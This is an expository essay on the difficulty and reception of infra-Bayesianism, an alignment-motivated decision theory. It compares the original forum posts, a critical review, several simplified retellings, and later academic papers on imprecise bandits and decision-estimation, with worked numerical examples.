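The forum also suited readers who wanted to know how the theory related to AI alignment, a connection that a mathematics journal would have had little reason to cover. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so Shimi opened his walk-through with the assumptions that Kosoy's programme depends on. Someone who replied to Demski wanted the new hire to understand alignment as well as mathematics, because much of an explanation's value to them would come from connecting the two.

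The presentation does seem to change with the audience. In November 2025, Kosoy gave a talk at the University of Sydney titled "Nonrealizable learning theory via imprecise probabilities". The title omits the prefix "infra-", and the abstract defines its two main technical terms in passing. A specialist could tell from the title alone which literature to look up. But Kosoy had also had five more years to think about how to explain the theory, so the audience may not be the only reason for the change.

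The forum can't be the whole explanation, because Garrabrant published difficult mathematics on the same site at about the same time, and at least one of his sequences got more discussion. It is fairer to say that the forum let Kosoy and Appel publish before anyone had written a self-contained account, and didn't require anyone to write one afterward.

### Readers who saw too little reason to go on

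The reader with a background in mathematics who could not tell whether the theory was worth the time suggested that the pay for Demski's job might matter to undecided people. Another reader asked for a one-page introduction because they thought people needed a reason to be interested before attempting anything longer.

A clearer explanation might have helped in both cases, but it did not help a commenter who asked why anyone would say the theory handles Newcomb's problem well. The commenter thought the Nirvana trick adds outcomes of infinite value only so that the agent will ignore them, and therefore returns whatever answer the modeller put in. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory don't need the trick. More importantly, she said, the usual decision theories assume that an agent already knows how the world works, when the interesting question is what it can learn. In a repeated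 game of this kind, an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward if the problem is pseudocausal, while an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach it.

The commenter accepted the point about learning as a useful insight and still planned to finish a shorter summary of the theory. But the exchange had persuaded them that they and Kosoy disagreed too much about fundamentals for a deep study to be worthwhile. This is probably the clearest example of someone turning away because of the theory's aims, but it is only one person, and they were responding to explanations in a comment thread, not to the original sequence.

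An unclear benefit can't explain why Demski and the reader who got lost in topology found the theory hard. Demski thought it promising, and the other reader still felt that there might be something there worth understanding.

### A critic who had spent three months on the theory

Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics and had spent much of a three-and-a-half-month fellowship on infra-Bayesianism, with Kosoy as his mentor. Yet in the critical review he wrote near the end of the fellowship, he said he was nowhere near understanding the theory in real detail. He also passed on Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the sequence. One commenter assumed that two of the three were the sequence's authors and asked who the third was.

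He was at least as worried about what readers would get for their effort. The posts begin with large problems, followed by what he called an "imposing wall of mathematical formulas". He had assumed that the mathematics solved a large part of these problems, but he found mostly definitions, theory-building and conjectures. He could very rarely point to a desirable property that someone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment. He did not blame Kosoy for this, because the problems were hard, and he thought the output was impressive given that basically only two people had worked on them for a few years.

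His verdict varied from problem to problem. The theory was not meant to make AIXI's enormous set of hypotheses manageable, or to deal with traps, which are actions whose harm an agent can never undo. It seemed to improve on classical theory when none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely, though he could not tell by how much. He thought it was well suited to problems like Newcomb's.

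Physicalism worried Matolcsi most. Its agents assign utilities to the computations that the universe runs, and these utilities cannot be negative. Such an agent would let people be tormented for ages in exchange for an ice cream, since the ice cream has some value and the torment counts for nothing. Matolcsi considered physicalism a failed framework for this reason, although he liked some of its ideas. He also struggled greatly to calculate even toy examples. Kosoy has called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered physicalism her best guess about the problem it addresses. LessWrong's list also includes an April 2025 post by Marcus Ogren on a version that allows negative utilities.

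Matolcsi had a more general doubt about idealised agents, which he illustrated with Napoleon. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, so he roughly approximated several mathematical ideals. But a better theory of those ideals would not have helped British generals predict his movements, or his teachers raise him to be a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expected the first really dangerous AI systems to be similarly messy. Kosoy guessed that a theory of the ideal would still give useful insights into systems that only approximate it.

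He therefore advised new researchers to try the underlying problems in their own way before spending months on the details of the sequence. This advice applies even to people who find the posts readable. He also suspected that some mathematicians, including himself, had chosen the theory mainly because it was the most mathematical option in alignment. If he was right, some of the readers best able to follow the posts did not have the best reasons for reading them.

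### How much the theory could guarantee

Matolcsi gave the technical basis for some of these doubts in a separate post published the same day, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He concluded that the general guarantees anyone could then prove for infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak", but that the theory might plausibly be a step towards better ones.

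One of his examples shows both the improvement and its limits. An agent receives a good observation on every turn whose number is divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12, and a bad observation on every other turn. It has two actions, one with no penalty and one with a penalty of 1, and neither affects what it observes. The action with no penalty is therefore better. But suppose a strange flaw makes the agent take the penalized action for as long as it sees exactly this sequence.

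A classical learner can have this flaw and still meet its guarantee. If it considers only environments with finitely many states, a long stretch of the sequence is extremely unlikely in all of them, so the flaw adds almost nothing to its expected losses. But if the world does produce the sequence, the learner loses 1 on every turn forever.

An infra-Bayesian learner can avoid this with a simple partial hypothesis that the observation is good on every multiple of 4 and every multiple of 9. The hypothesis leaves the other turns open. Suppose the agent loses 3 for each bad observation. If all the other turns, two-thirds of the total, are bad, it loses 2 a turn on average. If the exact sequence comes up instead, only about 61% of turns are bad, but the flaw adds a loss of 1 every turn, so the agent loses about 2.82 a turn. The flaw therefore raises the worst-case loss from 2 to 2.82, so an agent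 that does nearly as well as possible under this hypothesis can't have it, even though none of the agent's hypotheses describes the sequence exactly.

The protection disappears if no hypothesis accounts for most of the good observations. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that anything can happen. The worst case is a bad observation on every turn, for a loss of 3. This is more than 2.82, so the flaw no longer affects the worst case and the guarantee doesn't rule the flaw out.

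Matolcsi retold this as a story about an agent that has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand, and that expects the worst from everything it has no model of. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. After enough good events that its hypotheses can't explain, the guarantee no longer covers the agent's behaviour, and it might touch the stove again.

He considered adding hypotheses that limit how much harm the rest of the world does on average. But if the limit applies to a fixed number of turns, a world with longer and longer runs of bad luck will eventually exceed it. If it applies to the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on how long the agent lives, which the definition of learning doesn't allow.

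Kosoy answered that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, which any learner must sometimes do. She added that early chemists may also have looked foolish to the people around them. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already burned its hand many times, and that good weather shouldn't undo what it had learned. Kosoy then granted that the guarantee alone does not rule out touching the stove, but pointed out that a natural learning algorithm would do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it look worthwhile. She proposed a stricter standard that might rule it out, found a problem with it, and tentatively concluded that an agent with enough hypotheses might always have to touch the stove occasionally.

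Matolcsi was right about what the guarantee covers, but Kosoy's point about natural algorithms makes the gap look less worrying in practice. Matolcsi also gave his verdict in early 2023, before the papers on bandits and robust decision making.

### Internal and external results

Elsewhere, Matolcsi conceded that he had been somewhat unfair in saying that the theory had no results. He distinguished internal results, which are about the theory's own objects, from external results, which answer questions that people would ask without having heard of the theory. Complex analysis has both kinds. Cauchy's integral formula is an internal result about complex functions, and the same methods helped prove the prime number theorem, an external result about how often prime numbers occur. He counted the infra-Bayesian work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the other results as internal.

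Kosoy partly agreed, but thought that what counts as internal depends on the original problem. To someone who cares only about primes, nearly all of complex analysis is internal. She wanted a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is meant to be part of that theory, not just a tool for reaching it. Her results on bandits are toy models, but they may be necessary steps towards much stronger guarantees. She was comfortable with a programme that has no practical applications for a long time.

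That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but newcomers have to learn difficult mathematics now for a benefit that may come much later. Better writing would make the mathematics easier to learn, but it wouldn't bring the benefit any sooner. Readers seem to care a great deal about the benefit. By May 2026, Matolcsi's critical review had 109 points on LessWrong, while his technical post from the same day had 9, although each takes about half an hour to read.

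The difficulty of the posts also makes their benefit harder to judge. Some people overestimated it, as Matolcsi had at first. A group of young researchers asked him whether it was already feasible to combine several competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model. He took this as a sign that people believed the theory had more external results than it did.

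## Whether simpler presentations keep the content

Several people have rewritten the theory since 2022, and they left out very different parts of it. The results that still hold in their versions help show how much of the original difficulty came from the presentation.

### Infra-Bayesianism as a game

John Wentworth suspected that most of the difficulty was avoidable. In his *$500 Bounty/Contest* announcement of March 2023, he guessed that an infra-Bayesian agent is just a Bayesian that imagines an adversary in its environment. The theory would then be part of the theory of two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. He thought the existing posts rederived a lot of game theory in "the unnecessarily-abstract language of measure theory and convex sets".

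His translation starts from the maximin rule,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{e\in B}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U].$$

The agent picks a policy π, and the adversary, Murphy, then picks an environment e from a set B to minimise the expected utility U. The set is convex because players may choose their moves at random. For example, if Murphy can set the probability of rain at 0.10 or 0.25, tossing a fair coin between the two sets it at 0.175, and biased coins give every other value in between. Randomising never helps Murphy, though. If leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.90 at 0.10 and 0.75 at 0.25, any mixture is worth something in between, so the worst case is still 0.75.

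Kosoy apparently agreed with much of this. According to a commenter on the bounty, Kosoy had said in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result somewhere about the equivalence. Someone who had looked closely at the theory told one contributor to the prize that it might not be very insightful. The contributor came to expect that the theory would amount to game theory, but did not withdraw their money.

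Game language can also make the problem with updating easier to see, although Wentworth's short sample of what he wanted doesn't cover updating. In the coin example, Murphy chooses between COPY and REVERSE HEADS once, before the toss, and that choice holds on both heads and tails. An agent that sees heads, updates each environment separately and then looks for the worst case in effect gives Murphy a second move. The secured utility prevents this because it still includes the utility each environment would have given on tails. This explanation is much shorter than the one in the original posts, and it seems to be correct.

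But a single game corresponds to a single hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian learner considers many hypotheses, each with different limits on what Murphy can do, so it has to learn which game it is playing. Wentworth's sample leaves this learning out.

Some of the theory's results on learning exist in game form. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a player who repeats a game of H steps over K episodes. The player sees the game's state and its own payoffs but never the opponent's actions, so it can't learn the rules however long it plays.

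Tian and colleagues first proved that the player can't hope to match the best fixed policy in hindsight. Their proof uses a game that works like a combination lock, in which only one sequence of H moves earns the high reward and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. With 20 binary moves there are about a million sequences, so the player needs on the order of a million episodes to make real progress. The researchers therefore compared the player with the minimax value, the payoff that someone who knew the rules could guarantee against any opponent. Over K episodes, their algorithm's total shortfall from this value grows roughly like K^(2/3). After a million episodes, K^(2/3) is 10,000, so the average shortfall per episode is about 0.01 times a factor that depends on the size of the game.

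The minimax value is the same as the infra-Bayesian worst case. In the footnote that announced her bandit algorithm, Kosoy wrote that one could view this result as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian versions of Markov decision processes. Brittany Gelb explained the connection in *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, the fourth part of her introduction. A crisp supra-MDP is a Markov decision process with a credal set in place of each set of transition probabilities. It is also a zero-sum game in which Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set at each step. The earlier bound is especially useful here because it doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, and Murphy may have infinitely many distributions to choose from.

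Gelb gives the bound for E episodes, with |S| states and |A| actions, next to a later one from Appel and Kosoy:

$$H^2\,\bigl(|S|\,|A|\,E^2\bigr)^{1/3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H\sqrt{|S|^3\,|A|\,E}.$$

The later bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, as E^(1/2) instead of E^(2/3), but faster with the number of states. Unlike the earlier bound, it comes without an efficient algorithm, and nobody knows whether one could achieve E^(1/2) growth while keeping the other factors manageable.

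The best evidence for Wentworth's view is that a reader can follow a theorem about learning against the worst case, including its proof, without encountering credal sets or infradistributions. However, the theorem covers only agents that can see the state of the world at every step.

### Matolcsi's explanation without mathematics

Most of Wentworth's prize money went to Matolcsi's explanation, which contains no mathematics. In it, Murphy is a malevolent deity who knows the agent's whole policy in advance but has to obey some law, which the agent has to learn. A good policy has low regret under every law the agent considers. Regret under a law is how much more the agent loses than it would have lost with the best policy for that law.

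Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent predicting a sequence of bits. Suppose a law fixes every fourth bit at 1 and leaves the others to Murphy. Murphy can foresee every guess and make the guesses on the other bits wrong, so the best any policy can guarantee is to get a quarter of the bits right. Now suppose the actual sequence follows the pattern from his technical post, with a 1 at every position divisible by a square greater than 1 and a 0 everywhere else. An agent that always guesses 0 gets every fourth bit wrong, but it is right about 61% of the time, so it still meets the guarantee.

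Matolcsi would have found it more natural to prove that the agent learns the fourth bits. Kosoy disagreed because a wrong guess might make other bits easier to predict, and the agent's overall performance is what matters. So a reader can learn what the theory guarantees, and what its supporters disagree about, without formulas.

Matolcsi was able to leave out a-measures and the update rule because his agent chooses a complete policy at the start and is judged on the whole of it, so it never has to revise its plan partway through. The omission matters more for Newcomb's problem. To make the agent take one box, he adds a law that wipes out all its losses forever if it takes one box and finds it empty. He thought this was somewhat contrived, but less so in the full theory, which uses measures. A commenter asked why measures would help, which is hard to explain without introducing them.

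Wentworth called Matolcsi's short account, which has no formulas, the best conceptual explanation he had seen and the only introduction that described the theory in a really different way. He felt he now had a decent idea of what the theory does and roughly how, but not of how the ideas connect to the mathematics. A reading group was less satisfied and remained unsure about convexity, a central idea. The group wrote that Matolcsi had made no attempt to explain it, and he replied by quoting the paragraph in which he had explained it.

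### Jan's version for high-school readers

In 2022, a blogger named Jan tried to keep the update rule and explain it with pictures and high-school mathematics. In *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, someone looking for a phone in a dark room sees a red light on the right. They have two candidate priors, one favouring the left side of the room and the other the right, and no opinion about which is better. Jan applies the sequence's update rule to both, first with g set to 0 and then with g set to 1.

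In the original sequence, g is the utility the agent would have had without the observation. Jan describes it as how much a person cares about things that the observation has made unlikely. In Jan's simulation, the prior that poorly explained the light grows when g is 1. Jan concludes in *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* that the searcher follows the light but never discards the possibility that the phone is at the other end of the room.

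A small calculation suggests that the effect on the search is the opposite. Suppose the right-hand prior gave the light a probability of 0.5 and the left-hand prior gave it 0.1. Given the light, searching on the right succeeds with probability 0.9 under the right-hand prior and 0.2 under the left-hand prior. Searching on the left succeeds with probability 0.1 and 0.8, respectively. Each score below is the probability of the light multiplied by the chance of success, plus any utility secured if there had been no light.

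| g | Search | Score under right-hand prior | Score under left-hand prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | Left | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Right | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | Left | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The agent searches on the left, away from the light, when g is 0 and on the right when g is 1. The left-hand prior gains when g is 1, as it does in Jan's simulation, but the gain is in secured utility. The higher score makes this prior less likely to supply the worst case, so it has less influence on the decision.

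Jan said they didn't understand the motivation for this part. They had read the original explanation at least twice and still didn't understand the first of its three parts. One reader was left "much more confused than I was before" and couldn't see how g related to anything else in the post. Jan agreed that this was unclear, but thought a rigorous version would have needed an annoying amount of measure theory.

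The table needs only multiplication and addition, though, not measure theory. Jan's version lacked the agent's choice between two actions, which gives g its meaning. So this failure shows that someone could read the original posts carefully, reproduce the formula and still misunderstand what one of its main terms was for, but not that the update rule is too hard for high-school readers.

### Lorxus's version with the mathematics left in

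*Untangling Infrabayesianism*, by the user Lorxus, appeared in August 2023 and took almost the opposite approach. Lorxus blamed the original sequence's notation, calling it "frequently unclear, unintuitive, or just plain lacking", and thought readers were better off not knowing it. The new version was about 12,000 words long, or 28 PDF pages. It kept the dense mathematics, and readers needed some decision theory, topology, linear algebra and measure theory.

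The reader who knew some linear algebra but got lost in topology couldn't follow this version either, which suggests that notation was not the main obstacle. The request for a one-page introduction was also a response to this version's length. Lorxus referred readers who found it too difficult to *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, the version with exercises.

Lorxus wrote in the list of prerequisites that readers should know why no reasonable system of measurable sets can include every subset of a space. When someone asked what this meant, Lorxus gave a version of the standard proof that doesn't work, and later admitted to mixing up two versions. Readers don't need this fact about measure theory to understand an infra-Bayesian agent with finitely many outcomes, but it took up a good part of the discussion.

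The comments may not be representative, since people who read all 28 pages without difficulty had little reason to comment. One reader evidently read the definitions closely enough to find a misprint. Still, the complaints were about the length and the mathematics, and new notation did not address either.

### Gelb's introduction

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which came out between May and December 2025, cuts the mathematics much more than Lorxus did, but still states and proves theorems. Its second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the ordinary theory. It explains policies, losses and regret from the beginning, using a bird that has to find out which of three levers delivers the most seeds, and it assumes finitely many actions and observations. But a reader still needs to be comfortable with probability and accept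 some topology. For example, Gelb proves that the set of policies is compact, and explains that this matters because a continuous function on a compact set always has a lowest value. Without that fact, there might be no best policy to compare the agent with.

Gelb uses two imaginary environments to explain a limit on learning. In HeavenHell, an agent that goes left on its first move never suffers any loss, and one that goes right suffers the maximum loss for ever. In HeavenHell Opp, the directions are reversed. An agent that gives HeavenHell a probability of 0.4 and HeavenHell Opp 0.6 should go right, with an expected loss of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an agent that knew which environment it was in would lose nothing. This gap remains however patient the agent is, because the first move can't be undone. Readers who have seen this problem in the ordinary theory have less to learn when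 it appears in the infra-Bayesian version.

The third part introduces credal sets and shows why they have to be closed and convex. If an urn holds 100 red and black balls and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red, the probability of drawing red can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and that range is a credal set. The set made up of the ranges from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1 is closed but not convex, because an even mixture of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, which isn't in the set. The probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 form a convex set that isn't closed, because 0 and 1 are missing.

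The fourth part, on supra-MDPs, gives an example in which a conservation group decides each year whether to manage a local population of Sumatran tigers or do nothing. If it manages them, the chance that they die out that year is 0.06. If it does nothing, the chance depends on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to measure and changes over time. The group's best estimates are 0.2 for poor connections and 0.08 for better ones, so it uses a credal set that covers every probability from 0.08 to 0.2.

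Gelb describes how to find the best policy by working backwards from the last year. Suppose that a year without tigers costs 1, a year of management costs 0.1, and the group plans for three years. In the third year, there is no point in managing the tigers because nothing comes afterwards. The other two years look like this if the tigers are still alive:

| Year | Expected loss if managed | Worst-case expected loss if not |
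|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.1 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| First | 0.1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.16 = 0.37 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.53 |

The group should manage the tigers in both years. If it knew that the chance of extinction without management was always 0.08, it should do nothing in either year. The credal set therefore changes the decision, and the only difference from an ordinary calculation is that this one uses the worse end of the interval.

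Supra-MDPs also show how an incomplete hypothesis can be true. Suppose the real world has three states and the agent treats two of them as one. If the chance of moving to the third state is 0.1 from one of the merged states and 0.3 from the other, the agent's simplified model gives a range from 0.1 to 0.3. The true chance is always within this range, so any limit on the agent's losses in the simplified model also holds in the real world.

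Gelb's theorems are weaker but recognisable versions of the original ones. In the third part, she proves that a best policy exists for any prior over the infra-Bayesian hypotheses she considers. She also proves that if some family of policies can learn a countable class of these hypotheses, then so can any family that is optimal for a prior giving every hypothesis in the class nonzero weight. In her notes, she links these results to Propositions 5 and 12 of the original *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, and describes one as a special case. When she leaves a proof out of the main text, she often gives its main idea. For instance, she explains that a supra-MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state because an agent never loses by switching to the policy that is best for the state it is in.

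The biggest omission is the update rule. A commenter on the fifth part remarked that the sequence doesn't discuss updating at all. As in Matolcsi's explanation, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, so the theorems never require it to revise its beliefs in a consistent way. Leaving out updating removes the need for sa-measures, upper completion and the duality theorem, which take up most of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. The authors now recommend an introduction that omits the update rule, which the original introduction used to motivate its new objects.

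The few reactions so far are encouraging. One reader commented on the first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, that it was the best explanation they had seen. Readers of the third part corrected a detail in Gelb's description of the space of policies, so at least some people followed the topology closely. But these commenters clearly had strong mathematical backgrounds, so their comments are little evidence of how well the readers who gave up in 2020 would follow the series.

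One of them also found the definition of regret complicated. It averages over hypotheses, takes the worst case within each one, and then averages again over the outcomes of each environment. The reader asked why anyone would assign probabilities to hypotheses but not to the environments within them. One of the theory's authors replied that an agent might begin with a prior over hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each with a simpler, less precise one that keeps the same probability. The author added that their papers avoid the question by proving guarantees that hold for every hypothesis separately.

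### Where credal sets stop being enough

Gelb uses credal sets in the third and fourth parts "for mathematical simplicity", and they are enough unless the environment contains something that predicts the agent. The fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, therefore brings back contributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and replaces credal sets with supracontributions. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains zero and every contribution smaller than one of its members.

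Newcomb's problem hardly needs this. If the agent does something Omega has not predicted, that counts as a contradiction in the model, and all the probability is removed. The agent minimises loss, and removed probability adds none, so Murphy has no reason to choose a wrong prediction. That leaves an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a million dollars. This has the same effect as the Nirvana trick, without an infinite reward.

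The XOR blackmail problem makes better use of contributions. There is a 1% chance that a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites and can predict what the owner will do sends a letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, so the owner should refuse. Gelb counts the $1 million as a loss of 1 and the $1,000 as a loss of 0.001.

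| Owner's policy | Loss if the blackmailer predicts payment | Loss if the blackmailer predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0, with 0.01 of the probability removed | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, with 0.99 removed | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The owner refuses, as they should. Suppose someone instead used only credal sets and scaled the remaining probabilities back up to 1. If the owner refuses but the blackmailer predicted payment, only the 1% chance of termites is left, and scaling turns it into a certainty with a loss of 1. Refusing would then have a worst-case loss of 1 and paying a worst-case loss of 0.01099, so the owner would pay. Updating each distribution separately fails in a similar way.

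Anyone who knows the whole problem can find the correct answer without contributions, by working out that a payer expects to lose 0.01099 and a refuser 0.01. Contributions are useful because they let a learner treat the problem as one hypothesis among many, built from states and transitions like the others. Gelb states a theorem that if a problem is pseudocausal and repeats often enough, the best policy for a model built this way is also best for the original problem.

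Repetition can matter a lot. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box and a perfect predictor, the model fails because the problem isn't pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor instead fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, and an agent would take only the $1 million box whenever it saw it full. Murphy can still wrongly predict that this agent will take both boxes, but risks a contradiction in every round. From Gelb's definitions, the agent's worst-case average loss is about 0.99 over one round, 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.04 over 1,000. An agent that always takes both boxes stays at 0.99, so there is no reason to leave the extra money in a single round, but there is over a long series.

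A commenter noted that contributions, the theory's basic objects, correspond exactly to weighted probability measures, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern had already studied. One of the theory's developers replied that Halpern and his co-author Samantha Leung used a different decision rule, which minimises regret instead of expected loss and doesn't work very well with learning. A reader who knew Halpern's work would still find contributions familiar.

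### How general the objects need to be

Kosoy wrote in 2022 that it wasn't clear how general the theory's infradistributions need to be, from crisp to fully general. Physicalism seemed to work better with the kind that corresponds to contributions, while her first results on learning suggested a class even narrower than crisp. For a related project on logic, different kinds had different advantages. Gelb's introduction, finished more than three years later, doesn't go beyond contributions.

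The consistent update does need something extra, but much less than the original sequence introduces. Aryal and colleagues fit a-measures and the update into about a page. If μ is a probability distribution, λ its scale, b the secured utility and L marks the outcomes that fit the observation, then

$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\bigr).$$

This is the update from *Basic Inframeasure Theory* with renormalising as a separate step, and it uses no negative measures. The agent can store a short list of a-measures instead of an infinite set, because every corner of the new set comes from updating a corner of the old one. When the list has a single entry, the agent makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian in all four test environments.

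Their agent also solves Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't test the update, because the agent knows the predictor's accuracy and every payoff from the start. Suppose there is a possible $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box pays 10α on average and taking both pays 11 − 10α. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chooses accordingly. The program handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states, so this version doesn't replace the general theorems.

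| Result | What it needs | What a simpler account can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by the worst case | A set of distributions | Measure theory and topology |
| Regret bounds when the agent sees the state | A zero-sum game or credal sets | A-measures and updating |
| Existence of best policies, and learning from a prior | Credal sets and some topology | A-measures and updating |
| Repeated problems with a predictor | Contributions | Infinite rewards and sa-measures |
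| Consistent updating with finitely many outcomes | A-measures | Sa-measures and topology |
| The duality theorem for infinitely many outcomes | Full infradistributions | Little |

The results about what an agent can achieve with a policy chosen in advance lose the least when simplified, and they are probably the ones most readers interested in AI alignment would want first. Someone who wants an agent to reconsider its choice after each observation also has to learn about secured utility, but judging by the versions by Jan and by Aryal and colleagues, the hard part seems to be understanding its purpose. Only the duality theorem and the general theory built on it still require most of the original mathematics, and a reader who wants those has to read the posts that Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend as an introduction.

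## Whether academic papers are easier to read

Kosoy and Appel wrote papers for learning theorists, who study how quickly an algorithm can learn to do well. They could not assume that these readers knew the 2020 posts, so the papers had to explain the theory from the beginning. If publishing on a forum caused much of the difficulty, these papers should be easier to follow.

### Kosoy's work on bandits

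Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, prepares readers at length before defining the setting on page 23, with background starting on page 5 and motivation on page 17. The appendices start between pages 50 and 59 and continue past page 167, so they take up about two-thirds of the thesis.

The journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is 75 pages long, and the appendices start on page 20. Kosoy begins with three examples and reaches the formal setting on page 5. She defines a credal set and its worst-case value in a sentence each and refers readers to a textbook on imprecise probability. In the main text, she never uses the word "infra-Bayesian" or mentions the 2020 posts.

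One example is about traffic lights. People in a residential area drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and each route crosses a third road at its own intersection. Every day the city sets the lights and then counts the trips on each road. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected number of trips on the third road are both constant but unknown. The split of leisure trips between beach and cinema is unpredictable because it could depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

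Kosoy gives a formula for the total waiting time but no numbers. Suppose the lights have a 60-second cycle. A driver whose light is red for r seconds of it meets a red light with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, which makes r²/120 seconds overall. With 800 leisure trips and 400 trips on the third road, the total waiting times are:

| Lights | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
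|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds of green for each road at both intersections | 200 minutes | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 40 seconds of green for beach drivers, 20 for cinema drivers | 156 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |

The even setting is the best the city can guarantee with this cycle. An algorithm would have to learn the totals of 800 and 400 from the daily counts, but it wouldn't need to predict the split. The two standard kinds of bandit theory don't cover this problem. One assumes that each setting has a fixed distribution of results. The other needs either a limited number of settings or a reward that changes smoothly with the setting, but drivers might change their habits abruptly when a light gets slightly longer.

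This opening is much gentler than that of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. Referees probably had little influence on it, because the traffic and patient examples were already in the thesis six months before Kosoy submitted the article. She thanks her advisor, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, for "emphasizing the need for examples", and another reader of drafts for suggestions about the first two sections. Her advisor therefore seems to have asked for examples, which forum readers also wanted.

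After the examples, the paper gets hard quickly. Kosoy makes four assumptions about the hypotheses, constructs several norms (ways of measuring the size of a vector), and proves that the expected regret over N rounds grows roughly like

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{N}.$$

D_Z is the number of dimensions that describe the hypotheses, and D_W is the number of conditions each one imposes on the average outcome. R measures how large the hypotheses are in one of the new norms. Kosoy calls S a sine. Suppose a disc of radius 1 contains every possible average outcome, and a hypothesis is a straight line across it, allowing only the averages on the line inside the disc. For points on the line outside the disc, S is the smallest possible ratio of a point's distance from the disc to its distance from the nearest allowed average. S is small when the line barely cuts the disc, because a point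 just outside the disc can then be far from every allowed average. It is 0.6 if the line passes 0.8 from the centre, and 0.14 if it passes 0.99 from the centre. Since the bound contains 1/S, the guarantee is about four times weaker in the second case.

Kosoy grants that the quantities R and S might look complicated, but her thesis proves that bounds of this kind have to depend on them. This is unusually direct evidence that the difficulty is intrinsic, since no rewriting could remove them. A picture of a disc and a line would still have made S easier to understand, but the journal version goes straight from the definition to the theorem.

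Kosoy also works out the quantities for her example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment every month. Five unknown numbers describe how two of the patient's symptoms respond, and a third symptom is unpredictable. S is 1, R is at most 12, D_Z is 10 and D_W is 5, so the bound is about 4,600√N, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret over N months can't exceed 2N, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first five million months. Learning theorists are used to this, because they care mainly about how fast regret grows. Readers who want to know what infra-Bayesianism can do in practice might be disappointed.

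The thesis is also easier to read because it covers less. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, her forum post announcing the thesis, Kosoy said she had left out the extension to infradistributions that aren't crisp because it "requires too much additional context to motivate". Readers therefore don't encounter a-measures or the update rule, which caused much of the difficulty in the posts.

### Appel and Kosoy's paper on decision making

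Appel and Kosoy's paper takes up 83 pages of the conference proceedings. In the forum announcement, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Kosoy wrote that the paper assumes no knowledge of infra-Bayesianism. But it generalises a 2023 framework by Dylan Foster and colleagues, which she called the most general known theory of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning. Readers who don't know that framework have a lot to take in at once.

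One reader congratulated the authors and asked for more exposition. Kosoy replied, "Read the paper! :)" and explained that the first 13 pages cover all the results, the rest is proofs, and anyone who doesn't care about the examples can stop on page 11. About five-sixths of this paper is proofs, a larger share than in the three main posts of August 2020 and their proof posts. Academic readers expect to skip proofs, and nobody who complained about the posts seems to have objected to the amount of proof in the papers.

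Another reader, who claimed to be terrible at abstract thinking, tried to turn the announcement into a concrete example about a trading firm that forecasts share prices. The reader understood that each model gives a set of distributions for each action, and that the market may pick any distribution in the set. The reader put question marks only on parts about the learning algorithm. The reply called the description "roughly on the right track" and listed some inaccuracies.

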